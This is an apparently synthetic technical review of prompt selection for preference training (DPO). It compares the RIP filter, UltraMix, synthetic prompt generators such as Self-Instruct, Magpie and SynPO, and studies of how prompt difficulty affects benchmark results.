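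RIP does not measure clarity directly. "What is the capital of Australia?" is clear but fails the length test, because no sensible response to it has 1,878 characters. The 646 requests for very short replies fail for the same reason. RIP also removes clear prompts on which the model's worst response is bad, so it partly filters by difficulty.

The first two conditions left 6,762 of the 20,000 prompts, and the limit on the reward gap reduced these to 4,538. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it generates 64 responses to each of the 20,000 prompts. That makes 1.28 million responses, or about 280 for every prompt kept. With only eight responses per prompt, filtering still improved the score on a validation set, but by 0.0039 instead of 0.0067.

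### What the filter achieved

Yu and colleagues compared RIP with five other filters on the same 20,000 prompts. Two use Llama 3.1 405B to judge the text of the prompt, one as useful or not useful, and the other on a scale from 0 to 5. A third keeps prompts whose chosen response has high perplexity. A fourth keeps prompts with high instruction-following difficulty, meaning that the prompt does little to make the chosen response easier to predict. The fifth keeps prompts whose chosen and rejected responses share many words.

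| Filter | Prompts left | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Judge, useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Judge, scale from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| High perplexity | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| High instruction-following difficulty | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Word overlap between responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
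| RIP without the gap condition | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP scored highest on all three benchmarks, but its lead over the other filters was large only on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, its 95% confidence interval (41.6 to 44.9) lies above the interval for unfiltered data (35.9 to 40.1) but overlaps the intervals for the stricter judge and the word-overlap filter. On WildBench, it scored only 0.4 points higher than the judge with the finer scale.

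The smaller number of prompts does not explain the gain on AlpacaEval 2, because the score fell when the stricter judge left even fewer prompts. Selecting for long rejected responses also did not make the trained model's responses longer. They averaged 2,048 in length on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 2,134 for the model trained on all the prompts.

The two conditions on the rejected response account for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the gap condition raised the scores by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 points. Part of RIP's gain on AlpacaEval 2, its largest, may come from better rejected responses rather than better prompts. If the benefit came only from removing badly written prompts, a judge that reads the prompts should have achieved much of it, but the judge helped only on Arena-Hard and WildBench.

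RIP removed many poor prompts. The share that both models had given one of the two worst grades fell from 22.9% to 8.9%. The share of unsafe prompts fell from 12.3% to zero, because refusals are short and receive low scores. Removing the unsafe prompts also removes nearly every comparison that could teach the model when to refuse. Yu and colleagues did not run safety evaluations but recommended them as future work.

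The method also worked with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Yu and colleagues began with 40,000 prompts, sampled 32 responses to each, and applied the same cut-offs as before, which left 17,725 prompts. Running DPO on these instead of all 40,000 raised the score from 54.3 to 67.7 on AlpacaEval 2, from 70.5 to 82.9 on Arena-Hard and from 55.3 to 58.8 on WildBench. Without the filter, DPO had improved this model's Arena-Hard score by only three points.

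Whether a prompt counts as poor depends partly on the model. The filter removed most of a group of 466 prompts asking for comic, often crude stories about fictional characters, which the 8-billion-parameter model was reluctant to write. A more willing model might have produced good responses to them. When the researchers used the smaller model's responses to choose prompts for the larger one, the larger model scored 64.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.7 on Arena-Hard. These scores were well above those without filtering, but below those it reached when its own responses were used to choose the prompts.

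The gains vary with the source of the labels. When Llama 3.1 405B scored the responses instead of ArmoRM, RIP raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 40.1 to 44.3 and the Arena-Hard score from 41.1 to 42.5. On HelpSteer2, which has human ratings and only two responses per prompt, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.2 to 34.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 26.8 to 35.0. The best filter on HelpSteer2 was much simpler than the full method, using only the length of the rejected response.

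Adding more prompts of the same kind helped little. Yu and colleagues applied RIP to a larger part of WildChat until 20,000 prompts had passed, more than four times as many as before, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 57.8 to 58.5. They also had a model write new prompts, using the ones that passed as examples.

### UltraMix and the cost of strict filtering

Djuhera and colleagues filtered existing preference pairs without generating new responses. They combined the Tülu 3 preference data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, a general mixture called ORPO and a set of pairs about code. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and the reward model FsfairX scored both responses in each pair. In the four datasets other than the code pairs, the reward model's scores matched only 70 to 80% of the existing preferences.

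The labels also support one of the ideas behind RIP, since chosen responses to better-written prompts had higher reward scores in most of the datasets. The exception was the code dataset, where models still wrote working programs for some prompts with contradictory or missing requirements by making sensible assumptions.

The researchers built their own mixture, UltraMix, in stages:

1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and the reward model agrees that the chosen response is better.
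2. Within each dataset, remove the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen responses have the lowest scores. For the code dataset, keep only the top fifth.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which matters because the Tülu 3 data contains many UltraFeedback prompts. This left about 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 pairs about math and code, provided that the reward model agrees with the preference.
5. Add 3,000 pairs in which the user seeks information or the task involves reasoning. These have high reward scores, but some of their prompts are only of average quality.

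The table compares three versions of UltraMix with the full Tülu 3 data. The averages cover 14 benchmarks, mostly in knowledge, reasoning, math and code. Both models had first gone through SFT on the Tülu 3 data.

| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 272,898 | 53.96 | 80.35 | 59.56 | 78.04 |
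| UltraMix after step 3 | 170,000 | 54.16 | 79.38 | 60.48 | 77.28 |
| UltraMix after step 4 | 187,000 | 55.36 | 80.19 | 61.62 | 78.67 |
| UltraMix after step 5 | 190,000 | 56.04 | 81.13 | 62.05 | 79.88 |

The first version matched or beat the Tülu 3 data on average but scored up to a point lower on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit constraints. One point is only about five of IFEval's 541 prompts, so for a single model the loss could be chance. But Djuhera and colleagues also trained six other models, and the IFEval score was lower than with the Tülu 3 data in seven of the eight. With the final version, the IFEval score was higher than with the Tülu 3 data in all eight.

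Their explanation is that strict filtering removed too many requests for information and reasoning tasks, which they regard as training in following instructions. The size of this change is uncertain, because one table in the paper shows the share of information requests falling from 48.6% in the Tülu 3 data to 28.5% in the first version of UltraMix, while others show it falling from 38.3% to 31.4%. Also, about half of the recovery on IFEval came in step 4, which added math and code.

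Another possibility is that the filters removed the pairs that most resemble IFEval. The Tülu 3 data contains tens of thousands of prompts with explicit constraints. A response that obeys an odd constraint, such as using no capital letters, may get a low score from a general reward model even though it does what the user asked. Removing the lowest-scoring chosen responses would then remove many such pairs.

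The researchers' tests of individual filters fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Using only the reward filters lowered Llama's IFEval score to 77.61, and using only the prompt-quality filter lowered it to 79.74. Requiring the reward model to agree with the preference does not seem to lower the score by itself, since the score rose slightly, to 80.74, when the researchers applied only that requirement to the Tülu 3 data.

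Used alone, each type of filter lowered Llama's average over all the benchmarks, from 53.96 with the unfiltered Tülu 3 data to 51.74 with the reward filters and 53.29 with the prompt-quality filter. The full recipe reached 56.04, so restoring the balance of tasks was an important part of its success. Discarding every prompt below a quality threshold may remove whole kinds of request.

### The apparent conflict over HelpSteer3

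Djuhera and colleagues also reported worse results from RIP when they tested it on the single-turn part of HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human preferences. The filter they call RIP lowered the average score by 1.08 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Keeping only the pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human preference raised the averages by 0.72 and 0.37. The reported averages don't quite match the two leaderboard scores printed beside them, which imply slightly smaller losses from the RIP filter, of about 0.9 and 0.6 points.

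But this filter was not RIP, because it kept the pairs with the largest reward gaps, those above the 60th percentile, whereas RIP keeps pairs with small gaps. It also had no condition on the length or score of the rejected response, and these conditions produced most of RIP's gains. Djuhera and colleagues describe RIP as maximizing reward differences, which is the reverse of what Yu and colleagues proposed. The cause may be a misprint in the RIP paper, whose main text says the gap should be small but whose appendix lists the condition as "greater than" 0.042.

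Both studies tested large gaps and found them harmful. When Yu and colleagues kept the half of WildChat with the largest gaps, their validation score fell to 0.1799, from 0.1831 without filtering. The half with the smallest gaps scored 0.1854. Large gaps were also harmful on HelpSteer2.

A second comparison by Djuhera and colleagues used the same reversed rule, with a cut-off at the 75th percentile. For Qwen, the scores after filtering are within 0.03 points of those for the unfiltered Tülu 3 data on all 14 benchmarks. Two training runs on different data would hardly ever match so closely, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

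### Would RIP help on other benchmarks?

The HelpSteer3 result can be explained without differences in benchmarks and response sources, but those differences limit what we can conclude from RIP's success. Yu and colleagues evaluated their models only on benchmarks where a language model judges open-ended responses, while Djuhera and colleagues mostly used tests with a correct answer. RIP's selection of prompts with long rejected responses could hurt performance on such tests, because it would remove many short factual questions and simple math problems, and all prompts that set a low word limit. UltraMix shows that losing particular kinds of prompts can lower an individual score even when the average rises.

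The source of the responses seems less important. In the WildChat experiments, the model being trained wrote all the responses, so a poor rejected response showed that this model had trouble with the prompt. In HelpSteer3, as in most existing datasets, other models wrote them, so a poor response may only mean that a weak model wrote it, which should make the filter less accurate. Still, selecting by length worked well on HelpSteer2, where the responses came from ten other models.

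A fair test would apply the original rule to HelpSteer3 or the Tülu 3 data, compare the result with a random subset of the same size, and evaluate the models on both kinds of benchmark. It should also include a filtered set that keeps each task's original share of prompts, to separate the benefit of removing poor prompts from the harm of losing short ones.

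## Prompts written by language models

Synthetic prompts are cheap, and a developer can request them for skills that users seldom ask about, such as obeying an exact word limit. But if a developer asks a model ten thousand times for a question that a user might ask, many of the results will be variations on a few themes. The main generation methods differ in what they add to the request to prevent this.

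### Imitating and rewriting existing prompts

Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, draws a few prompts at random from a pool, lists them as sample tasks and has a model continue the list. Yu and colleagues used eight examples at a time and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write the new prompts. They discarded near-copies, which they detected with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They also discarded prompts that contained words such as "picture" or "graph", because a text-only model usually can't handle these requests.

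Suppose two of the examples are "Suggest a vegetarian dinner for four" and "Write a packing list for a weekend of camping". The model might continue with "Plan five school lunches that don't need a fridge". The subject is new, but the length, tone and difficulty are much the same. Faults carry over too, so a pool with pasted fragments that lack instructions will produce more of them. Mixing unrelated examples can also produce unnatural requests, such as a bedtime story that has to include a Python function.

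To avoid such mixtures, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, sorted their example prompts into eight categories, such as storytelling and programming, and took both examples for each new prompt from the same category. They also had the model reason before writing each prompt (CoT stands for chain of thought), by listing what the two examples have in common and then planning a similar prompt. For the dinner and camping prompts, the list might contain "planning ahead" and "practical limits".

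Evol-Instruct starts from a single prompt and has a model rewrite it. In-depth rewriting makes the prompt harder by adding constraints, details or reasoning steps. The dinner prompt might become "Suggest a vegetarian dinner for four that costs under $15, uses one pan and contains no nuts". In-breadth rewriting produces a new prompt in the same area but on a less common subject, such as "What did vegetarians eat on long sea voyages?" Developers can rewrite the results again, but repeated rewriting tends to produce prompts that no response can satisfy. After a few rounds, the dinner might have to be ready in ten minutes and use dried beans cooked from scratch. Both responses in the preference pair would then fail.

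Developers also have to choose which prompts to rewrite. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) made this choice between rounds of DPO. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The larger the gap between the best and worst scores, the more likely the method is to select the prompt for rewriting. Starting from UltraFeedback's prompts, the method raised the Arena-Hard score of Gemma 2 9B from 51.6 to 60.1 with DPO. Part of the gain may come from the new responses and additional updates that any further round of training brings. But in their experiments with online training, the results were comparable to those from six times as many human prompts.

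The rule used by Ye and colleagues favors prompts with large gaps, while RIP removes such prompts. The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, because Ye and colleagues used the gap to choose starting points for new prompts, and UltraFeedback probably contains less junk than WildChat. A large gap may mean that a prompt is unclear, or that the model sometimes gives a good answer and could learn to do so more often.

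### Generating prompts without examples

Magpie requires no existing prompts. Chat models train on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. If a developer gives such a model only the marker that opens the user's turn, the most likely continuation is a user's request. The developer stops the model at the end of that turn, saves the text as a prompt, and repeats the process thousands of times with random sampling. The prompts reflect the conversations in the model's training data, so subjects that were rare there are also rare among the prompts. The developer must also be able to feed raw text to the model, which most commercial services do not allow.

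Lambert and colleagues included Magpie 8B, a model trained on Magpie data, in their evaluation of Tülu 3. It scored higher than their own 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2 (49.0 to 34.5), but lower on IFEval (38.8 to 82.4) and MATH (5.1 to 43.7). They attribute many of the lowest scores in that comparison to formatting errors. The finished models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts.

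Another way to vary the prompts is to include a persona, a short description of an invented person, in each request. Lambert and colleagues used about 250,000 personas from a collection called Persona Hub. To produce prompts with constraints, they wrote 33 example instructions that covered all 25 constraint types in IFEval, then gave GPT-4o one persona and one example at a time. For math and programming prompts, they gave it a persona but no example. A persona may change only the surface details of a prompt, so that a nurse gets a word problem about boxes of pills and a baker gets the same problem about trays of loaves.

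*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynPO, which trains a model specifically to write prompts. The training data came from 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A program extracted two keywords from each prompt and added an unrelated one from another prompt, and the model learned to reconstruct the original prompt from all three. For the dinner prompt, the keywords might be "vegetarian dinner", "four" and the unrelated "exchange rate". Including an unrelated keyword teaches the model to ignore words that do not fit. GPT-4 Turbo rated the quality of the generated prompts at 8.99 out of 10, compared with 7.92 for prompts from a generator trained without the unrelated keywords.

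The generator writes each new prompt from three keywords. All three come from the same paragraph of web text, so that they are related, and each prompt uses a different paragraph. Prompts written from one keyword were slightly more alike. The quality rating fell to 7.08 when the generator used ten keywords, presumably because few sensible questions involve ten given keywords.

### Imitated prompts compared with user prompts

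Yu and colleagues' study of RIP provides the closest comparison between model-written prompts and user prompts. For every set of prompts, they used the same model and response pipeline as in the filtering experiments. Their Self-RIP method generates new prompts by imitating filtered examples, then filters the results.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
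| WildChat | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, filtered | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Self-Instruct from unfiltered examples | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Self-Instruct from unfiltered examples, then filtered | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Self-Instruct from filtered examples | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Self-RIP | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Prompts that imitated unfiltered WildChat did about as well as WildChat itself. (Two other tables in the paper list their WildBench score as 41.0, which is still slightly lower than WildChat's.) Choosing better examples raised all three scores with the same number of prompts.

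Self-RIP had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, but filtered WildChat did better on Arena-Hard and WildBench. The Arena-Hard difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely. On WildBench, Self-RIP scored lower in all five task categories, by 2.6 to 3.8 points. Self-RIP also had four times as many prompts as filtered WildChat. With 20,000 prompts, a similar number to Self-RIP's, filtered WildChat scored 58.5 on AlpacaEval 2, only 1.7 points lower.

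Each synthetic prompt in the table was generated from eight user prompts, so the experiment does not cleanly compare synthetic data with human data. It shows that a model can extend a good set of user prompts, but not how well the model would have done without them.

For the synthetic sets, Yu and colleagues applied only the filter's two conditions on the rejected response, that it be long and have a high score. About 34% of the WildChat prompts met both conditions, compared with 81% of the synthetic prompts that imitated unfiltered WildChat and 94% of those that imitated filtered WildChat. The model evidently left out much of the noise in its examples. It may also have written fewer prompts that call for a short answer, which the filter rejects even when they are clear.

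In the last row of the table, filtering removed only 6% of the prompts that imitated filtered examples, yet the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 6.6 points and WildBench's coding score fell from 44.6 to 38.2. It would be surprising if removing so few prompts had such large effects in opposite directions. Some of the difference may be due to variation between training runs, which would also make the gap between Self-RIP and filtered WildChat less meaningful.

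### Planning before writing

The follow-up study on CoT-Self-Instruct controlled the amount of data better by using 5,000 preference pairs for every method. It used the same starting model as the first study but a different reward model. The table shows the average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each with two judges. These scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Prompts | Without filtering | With filtering |
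|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Both synthetic methods used example prompts from WildChat that had already passed RIP, so they should be compared with filtered WildChat, which scored 50.7, rather than unfiltered WildChat, which scored 46.8. Plain imitation did slightly worse than filtered WildChat, while imitation with a plan did three to four points better. Self-RIP also lost its earlier advantage on AlpacaEval 2, where filtered Self-Instruct scored 55.2 and filtered WildChat 57.6 with the same judge model. The follow-up's version of Self-Instruct used two examples per prompt instead of eight, but the reversal still suggests that the benefit of simple imitation is fragile.

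The gain from planning is more convincing, since the only intended difference from Self-Instruct is how the model writes the prompt. Still, the gain may come partly from the responses. Yu and colleagues note that their synthetic prompts tended to be more complex than human ones and to elicit longer responses, and that training on these can make a model's responses keep getting longer. They therefore considered length when choosing pairs for all the methods, preferring the shorter response when scores were similar.

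### Tülu 3's personas and relaxed constraints

Lambert and colleagues separately added three sets of persona-based preference data to a mixture of prompts reused from SFT. The set with constraints produced the seven-point gain on IFEval described earlier, but the math and programming sets did not improve the benchmarks they targeted. Adding one of these two sets lowered the overall average from 60.5 to 58.7, and adding the other lowered it to 60.1. Either one lowered the score on HumanEval, which tests programming, from 86.1 to below 83.

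The team kept nearly 255,000 of the math and programming prompts for SFT but used none in the final preference mixtures. A prompt is useful for SFT if it comes with a good answer, but DPO also needs a pair of answers whose difference is worth learning. The team built the pairs in the constraint set in a way that guaranteed such a difference.

Suppose the original prompt is "Suggest a vegetarian dinner for four in exactly three sentences, without the word 'cheese'". The chosen response obeys both constraints. GPT-4o then rewrites the prompt to relax one of them, for example by dropping the ban on "cheese". A response to the rewritten prompt recommends a lasagne with cheese, which answers the new prompt well but breaks the original instructions. DPO trains on the original prompt, with this answer as the rejected response.

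The two dinners may be equally appealing and equally well written, so the main difference between them is the broken constraint. No judge has to find the error, because rewriting the prompt introduced it. The method can still fail if the response to the relaxed prompt obeys the dropped constraint by accident. A lentil curry, for instance, may never mention cheese. Training on the pair would then penalize a response that has nothing wrong with it. A program could detect such cases for constraints like those in IFEval.

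Another experiment suggests that this way of making pairs matters a lot. The team added constraints to prompts from the older Tülu 2 data and built more than 66,000 pairs in the usual way, from judged responses. A program then checked the chosen responses, which the judge had rated highest, and found that roughly 60% did not obey their constraints. DPO on the remaining pairs, about 26,000, raised the IFEval score by only one point. The rejected responses in those pairs may also have obeyed the constraints, in which case the model could learn little about following constraints from the comparison. The two experiments used different prompts and baseline mixtures, so the gap between one point and seven is only a rough guide to the effect of how the pairs were made.

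### Four rounds of SynPO

SynPO's results are weak evidence about the effect of its prompts. In each round, the prompt generator wrote about 50,000 new prompts. The initial SFT model wrote the rejected responses. The current model drafted the chosen responses, and a second model, trained to make such drafts more like GPT-4 Turbo's responses, improved them. A scoring model then removed pairs whose scores did not clearly differ. Dong and colleagues added 10,000 pairs per round to a growing dataset and retrained the initial model on all of it. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and averages the log-probability over a response's tokens.

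After four rounds, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 6.6 to 34.0 for Mistral 7B and from 5.4 to 32.1 for Llama 3 8B. Training on the full UltraFeedback preference data gave scores of 21.5 and 22.0, respectively. On Arena-Hard, both models peaked in the third round and lost about a point in the fourth. Each round changed the prompts, the responses and the amount of data at once, so the gains can't be attributed to any one of them.

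In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B, Dong and colleagues isolated the effect of the prompts. They took 20,000 prompts from each source and ran a single round of training, first with SynPO's responses and then with a simpler method that samples five responses and pairs the best with the worst. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores with and without the length correction.

| Prompts | SynPO responses, LC | Sampled responses, LC | SynPO responses, raw | Sampled responses, raw |
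|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 23.8 | 7.8 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 21.7 | 9.1 | 21.4 | 4.6 |
| SynPO | 24.3 | 9.2 | 24.5 | 5.3 |
| SynPO and UltraFeedback mixed | 23.4 | 14.2 | 29.4 | 6.9 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that SynPO's prompts are more effective than UltraFeedback's. SynPO's length-controlled scores are higher by 0.5 and 1.4 points, but its raw scores are about a point lower in both cases, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. UltraFeedback also represents human prompts poorly. Dong and colleagues label it "manual collection", although models wrote many of its prompts, including those from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. SynPO's generator also learned from UltraFeedback prompts.

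The choice of response method changed the length-controlled score by 9 to 16 points, while the choice among the three unmixed prompt sources changed it by less than three. The same model scored only 10.6 in the first round of the main experiment, which used SynPO's own prompts, so the details of the setup can also matter more than the source of the prompts.

### Do generated prompts become narrower?

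A generator that learns from its own output could lose variety over time. Suppose 5% of the example prompts are about poetry, and the model writes 10% fewer poetry prompts than its examples imply. After one round, the share is 4.5%. If the new prompts replace the examples and the same 10% drop happens in every round, the share falls to about 1.7% after ten rounds. If the examples always come from the original pool, it stays at 4.5%.

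Most of the experiments above avoid this loop. Yu and colleagues drew their examples from a fixed pool. Dong and colleagues trained SynPO's prompt generator once and took fresh keywords from web text in every round, so its four rounds do not test whether prompts narrow. The method of Ye and colleagues has a higher risk of narrowing because each round rewrites prompts from the previous one and favors those with large reward gaps, although in-breadth rewriting should counteract some of this. Direct measurements of topics and wording over several rounds are hard to find.

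The evidence on single sets of prompts is better. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compares two persona-based sets with two sets that people wrote, Dolly and No Robots. One of its measures is how much a program can compress the text, since repetitive text compresses more. The human sets shrank by factors of 2.58 and 2.47, Persona Hub's own instructions by 2.84, and Tülu 3's persona prompts with constraints by 3.20. The synthetic sets were also less varied on the other four measures, which covered repeated phrases, grammatical patterns and similarity between texts.

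Some of this repetition is deliberate. All of Tülu 3's constraint prompts derive from 33 example instructions, so phrases such as "exactly three paragraphs" are bound to recur. The measures mostly concern wording, and a set with repetitive wording can still cover many subjects. The constraint prompts were the least varied of the four sets by most of the measures, yet they were the ones that raised the IFEval score in DPO, so limited variety may do no harm when training a narrow skill.

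Synthetic prompts are not always less varied than their sources. In samples of 1,000 prompts, Dong and colleagues found that the embeddings of SynPO's prompts were less similar to one another than those of prompts from UltraFeedback, UltraChat or Self-Instruct. SynPO's keywords come from a million paragraphs of web text, which probably supply more variety than a persona does when every request also includes one of the same few examples.

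Filtering can narrow a set of prompts even if the generator does not. In the CoT-Self-Instruct study, Yu and colleagues noticed that a single cut-off for reward scores changed the mix of topics, because typical scores differ by topic. Instead, they had the model write 32 prompts from each pair of examples and kept only the prompt whose lowest-scoring response scored highest, so each pair contributed one prompt, whatever its topic.

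The size of the pool of example prompts also affected preference training. When Yu and colleagues cut the pool for Self-RIP from 4,538 prompts to 256, the AlpacaEval 2 score without filtering fell from 53.6 to 50.0. With filtering, it fell only from 60.2 to 58.9, although fewer of the new prompts passed the filter.

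## How hard the prompts should be

In most experiments, DPO works better with prompts that the model already answers well, though the results depend heavily on how researchers measure difficulty. One might instead expect prompts of middling difficulty to work best, since responses to a very easy prompt may differ too little for a judge to compare, and responses to a very hard one may all be poor.

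### What difficulty means

Labelled difficulty is a judge model's rating of how hard a prompt is, based only on the prompt's text. Mean reward is the average score that a reward model gives to several responses from the model being trained, so a low mean reward indicates that the prompt is hard for that model. The two measures can differ. A judge may rate "Write a limerick about a dog without using the letter e" as easy, but many models will use the letter anyway. A model with good training in chemistry may correctly answer every time a graduate-level question that the judge rated as hard.

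Some researchers also call a preference pair difficult when its two responses are nearly equally good. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues measure this by the gap between the two responses' rewards. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) instead ranks preference examples by the model's validation loss. The same prompt can produce some pairs that are close in quality and others that are not, so these studies don't directly show which prompts a developer should choose.

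### Two prompts with four responses each

Sampled rewards can also be summarized by their spread. The reward gap between the best and worst responses is the simplest measure. Guo and colleagues propose preference variance, which uses all the responses. For responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the reward model's probability of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ is $p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, and the preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half:

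$$\text{PVar} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Suppose a model writes four responses to each of two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, −5 |
| Mean reward | 6 | 1 |
| Reward gap | 4 | 8 |
| Preference variance | 0.155 | 0.125 |

Prompt A has six possible pairs, of which four are 4 points apart and two are ties. A difference of 4 points gives a probability of 0.982, which is 0.482 above one half, and 0.482 squared is 0.232. Ties contribute nothing, so the average over the six pairs is 0.232 × 4/6, or 0.155. Prompt B has three pairs that are 8 points apart and three ties. A difference of 8 points gives a probability of 0.9997, so the average is about 0.25 × 3/6, or 0.125.

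Prompt B is harder by mean reward and has twice the reward gap, but prompt A has the higher preference variance. Once one response's reward is about five points above another's, the probability that it is preferred exceeds 0.99, and a larger difference adds almost nothing. Preference variance therefore depends mostly on how many pairs of responses have clearly different rewards, while the reward gap depends only on the highest and lowest rewards. Preference variance cannot exceed 0.25, because a probability can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5.

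Neither the reward gap nor the preference variance depends on how good the responses are overall. Adding ten points to every score for prompt B would raise its mean reward to 11 but leave both measures of spread unchanged.

### Most prompts in open datasets look medium or hard

Djuhera and colleagues studied five open DPO datasets and had Llama 3.3 70B rate each prompt from very easy to very hard, based on how much thinking it demands. The model rated most prompts medium or hard and a smaller share easy. The researchers suggest that challenging prompts may help preference training.

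The difficulty labels describe what developers put into their datasets, so they can't show how a different mix would have performed. Medium and hard prompts dominate both the strongest and the weakest of these datasets. DPO on the Tülu 3 data raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.9 points, while DPO on HelpSteer2 raised it by less than half a point. The two datasets also differ in size, responses and prompt quality, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of difficulty. UltraMix, the researchers' own mixture, leaves out only prompts labelled "very easy", and none of their tests isolates the effect of removing those prompts.

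Unexpectedly, prompts labeled as harder tended to have higher reward scores for both chosen and rejected responses in every dataset except the one made only of code. A developer who measured difficulty by mean reward would call many of these prompts easy. One possible reason is that demanding prompts are often more detailed and draw longer, more careful answers, which reward models tend to score highly. The responses also came from many models, some much stronger than the one a developer would be training.

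### Prompts with low mean reward train worse

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, directly tested mean reward as a measure of prompt difficulty. They used about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts and scored on-policy responses with the Skywork reward model. They averaged the rewards of ten responses to measure each prompt's difficulty. For training, they sampled five responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. Their main experiments used the Tülu 3 8B SFT model and Mistral 7B Instruct.

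To check the difficulty ranking, the researchers first drew 200 prompts from each quarter of it and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 10. Sorted into four bins, the ratings matched the quarters in more than 85% of cases. The ranking was also partly consistent across models. The rankings for Tülu and a Llama model had a correlation of 0.68, and their hardest quarters, with roughly 15,000 prompts each, had over 9,000 prompts in common, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. Replacing Skywork with ArmoRM, the reward model from the RIP experiments, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.72 with the original.

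One of their checks does not support their conclusion. They compared the distribution of mean rewards from ten samples with that from twenty, and took a p-value below 0.05 as a sign that ten are enough, but a low p-value in that test is evidence that the distributions differ. The difference may not matter much in practice, since even a trivial one would be statistically significant with 61,000 prompts.

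The researchers then trained each model on the hardest quarter of the prompts and, separately, on three random samples of the same size from the rest. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the scores for the three random samples averaged. It also includes a later test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
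| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts improved every model by at least six points, but easier prompts added another 5.3 points for Tülu and 2.7 for Mistral. Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the worst of the three draws beat the hardest quarter for both models. When Xiao and colleagues trained a separate model on each quarter, scores rose at every step from the hardest to the easiest.

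Adding the hard prompts to the rest of the data did not help either. Tülu and Mistral both scored slightly higher when trained without the hardest quarter of the prompts than when trained on all of them.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the difference between hard and easier prompts nearly disappeared. Xiao and colleagues conclude that more capable models tolerate hard prompts better. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, which is the same size as Tülu and differs from it mainly in how Meta post-trained it. If they are right, a prompt that is too hard for one model may work well for another, so developers would need to measure difficulty again for each model.

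### Attempts to make hard prompts useful

Xiao and colleagues tried three remedies with Tülu, and compared each with ordinary training on the full dataset, which scored 34.4 on AlpacaEval 2.

Curriculum learning, in which training starts with the easiest prompts and moves to harder ones, scored 33.8, compared with 34.4 for the baseline. Two other methods tried to find better chosen responses to the hardest prompts. The first sampled 20 responses instead of five, and its two versions scored 33.6 and 33.2. The second took the chosen responses from a much larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct. One version matched the baseline at 34.4, and the other scored only 26.1.

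They argue that these failures rule out poor chosen responses as the cause of the problem, but the failures don't establish that. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 responses is on average only about 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of five, so it may still be poor on a prompt that the model can't handle. Responses from the larger model are better, but they are also off-policy, so using them changes more than the quality of the chosen responses.

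Both remedies also improved only the chosen response, which widens the reward gap if the rejected response is equally bad. In the RIP experiments, models trained worse on prompts with large gaps. Pairing the best response with a middling rejected one would have tested whether the rejected response was the problem.

### Keeping only the easiest prompts

Discarding most of the prompts did work. Xiao and colleagues kept the 30% with the highest mean reward, about 18,000 prompts, and compared them with a random 30% and with the full dataset.

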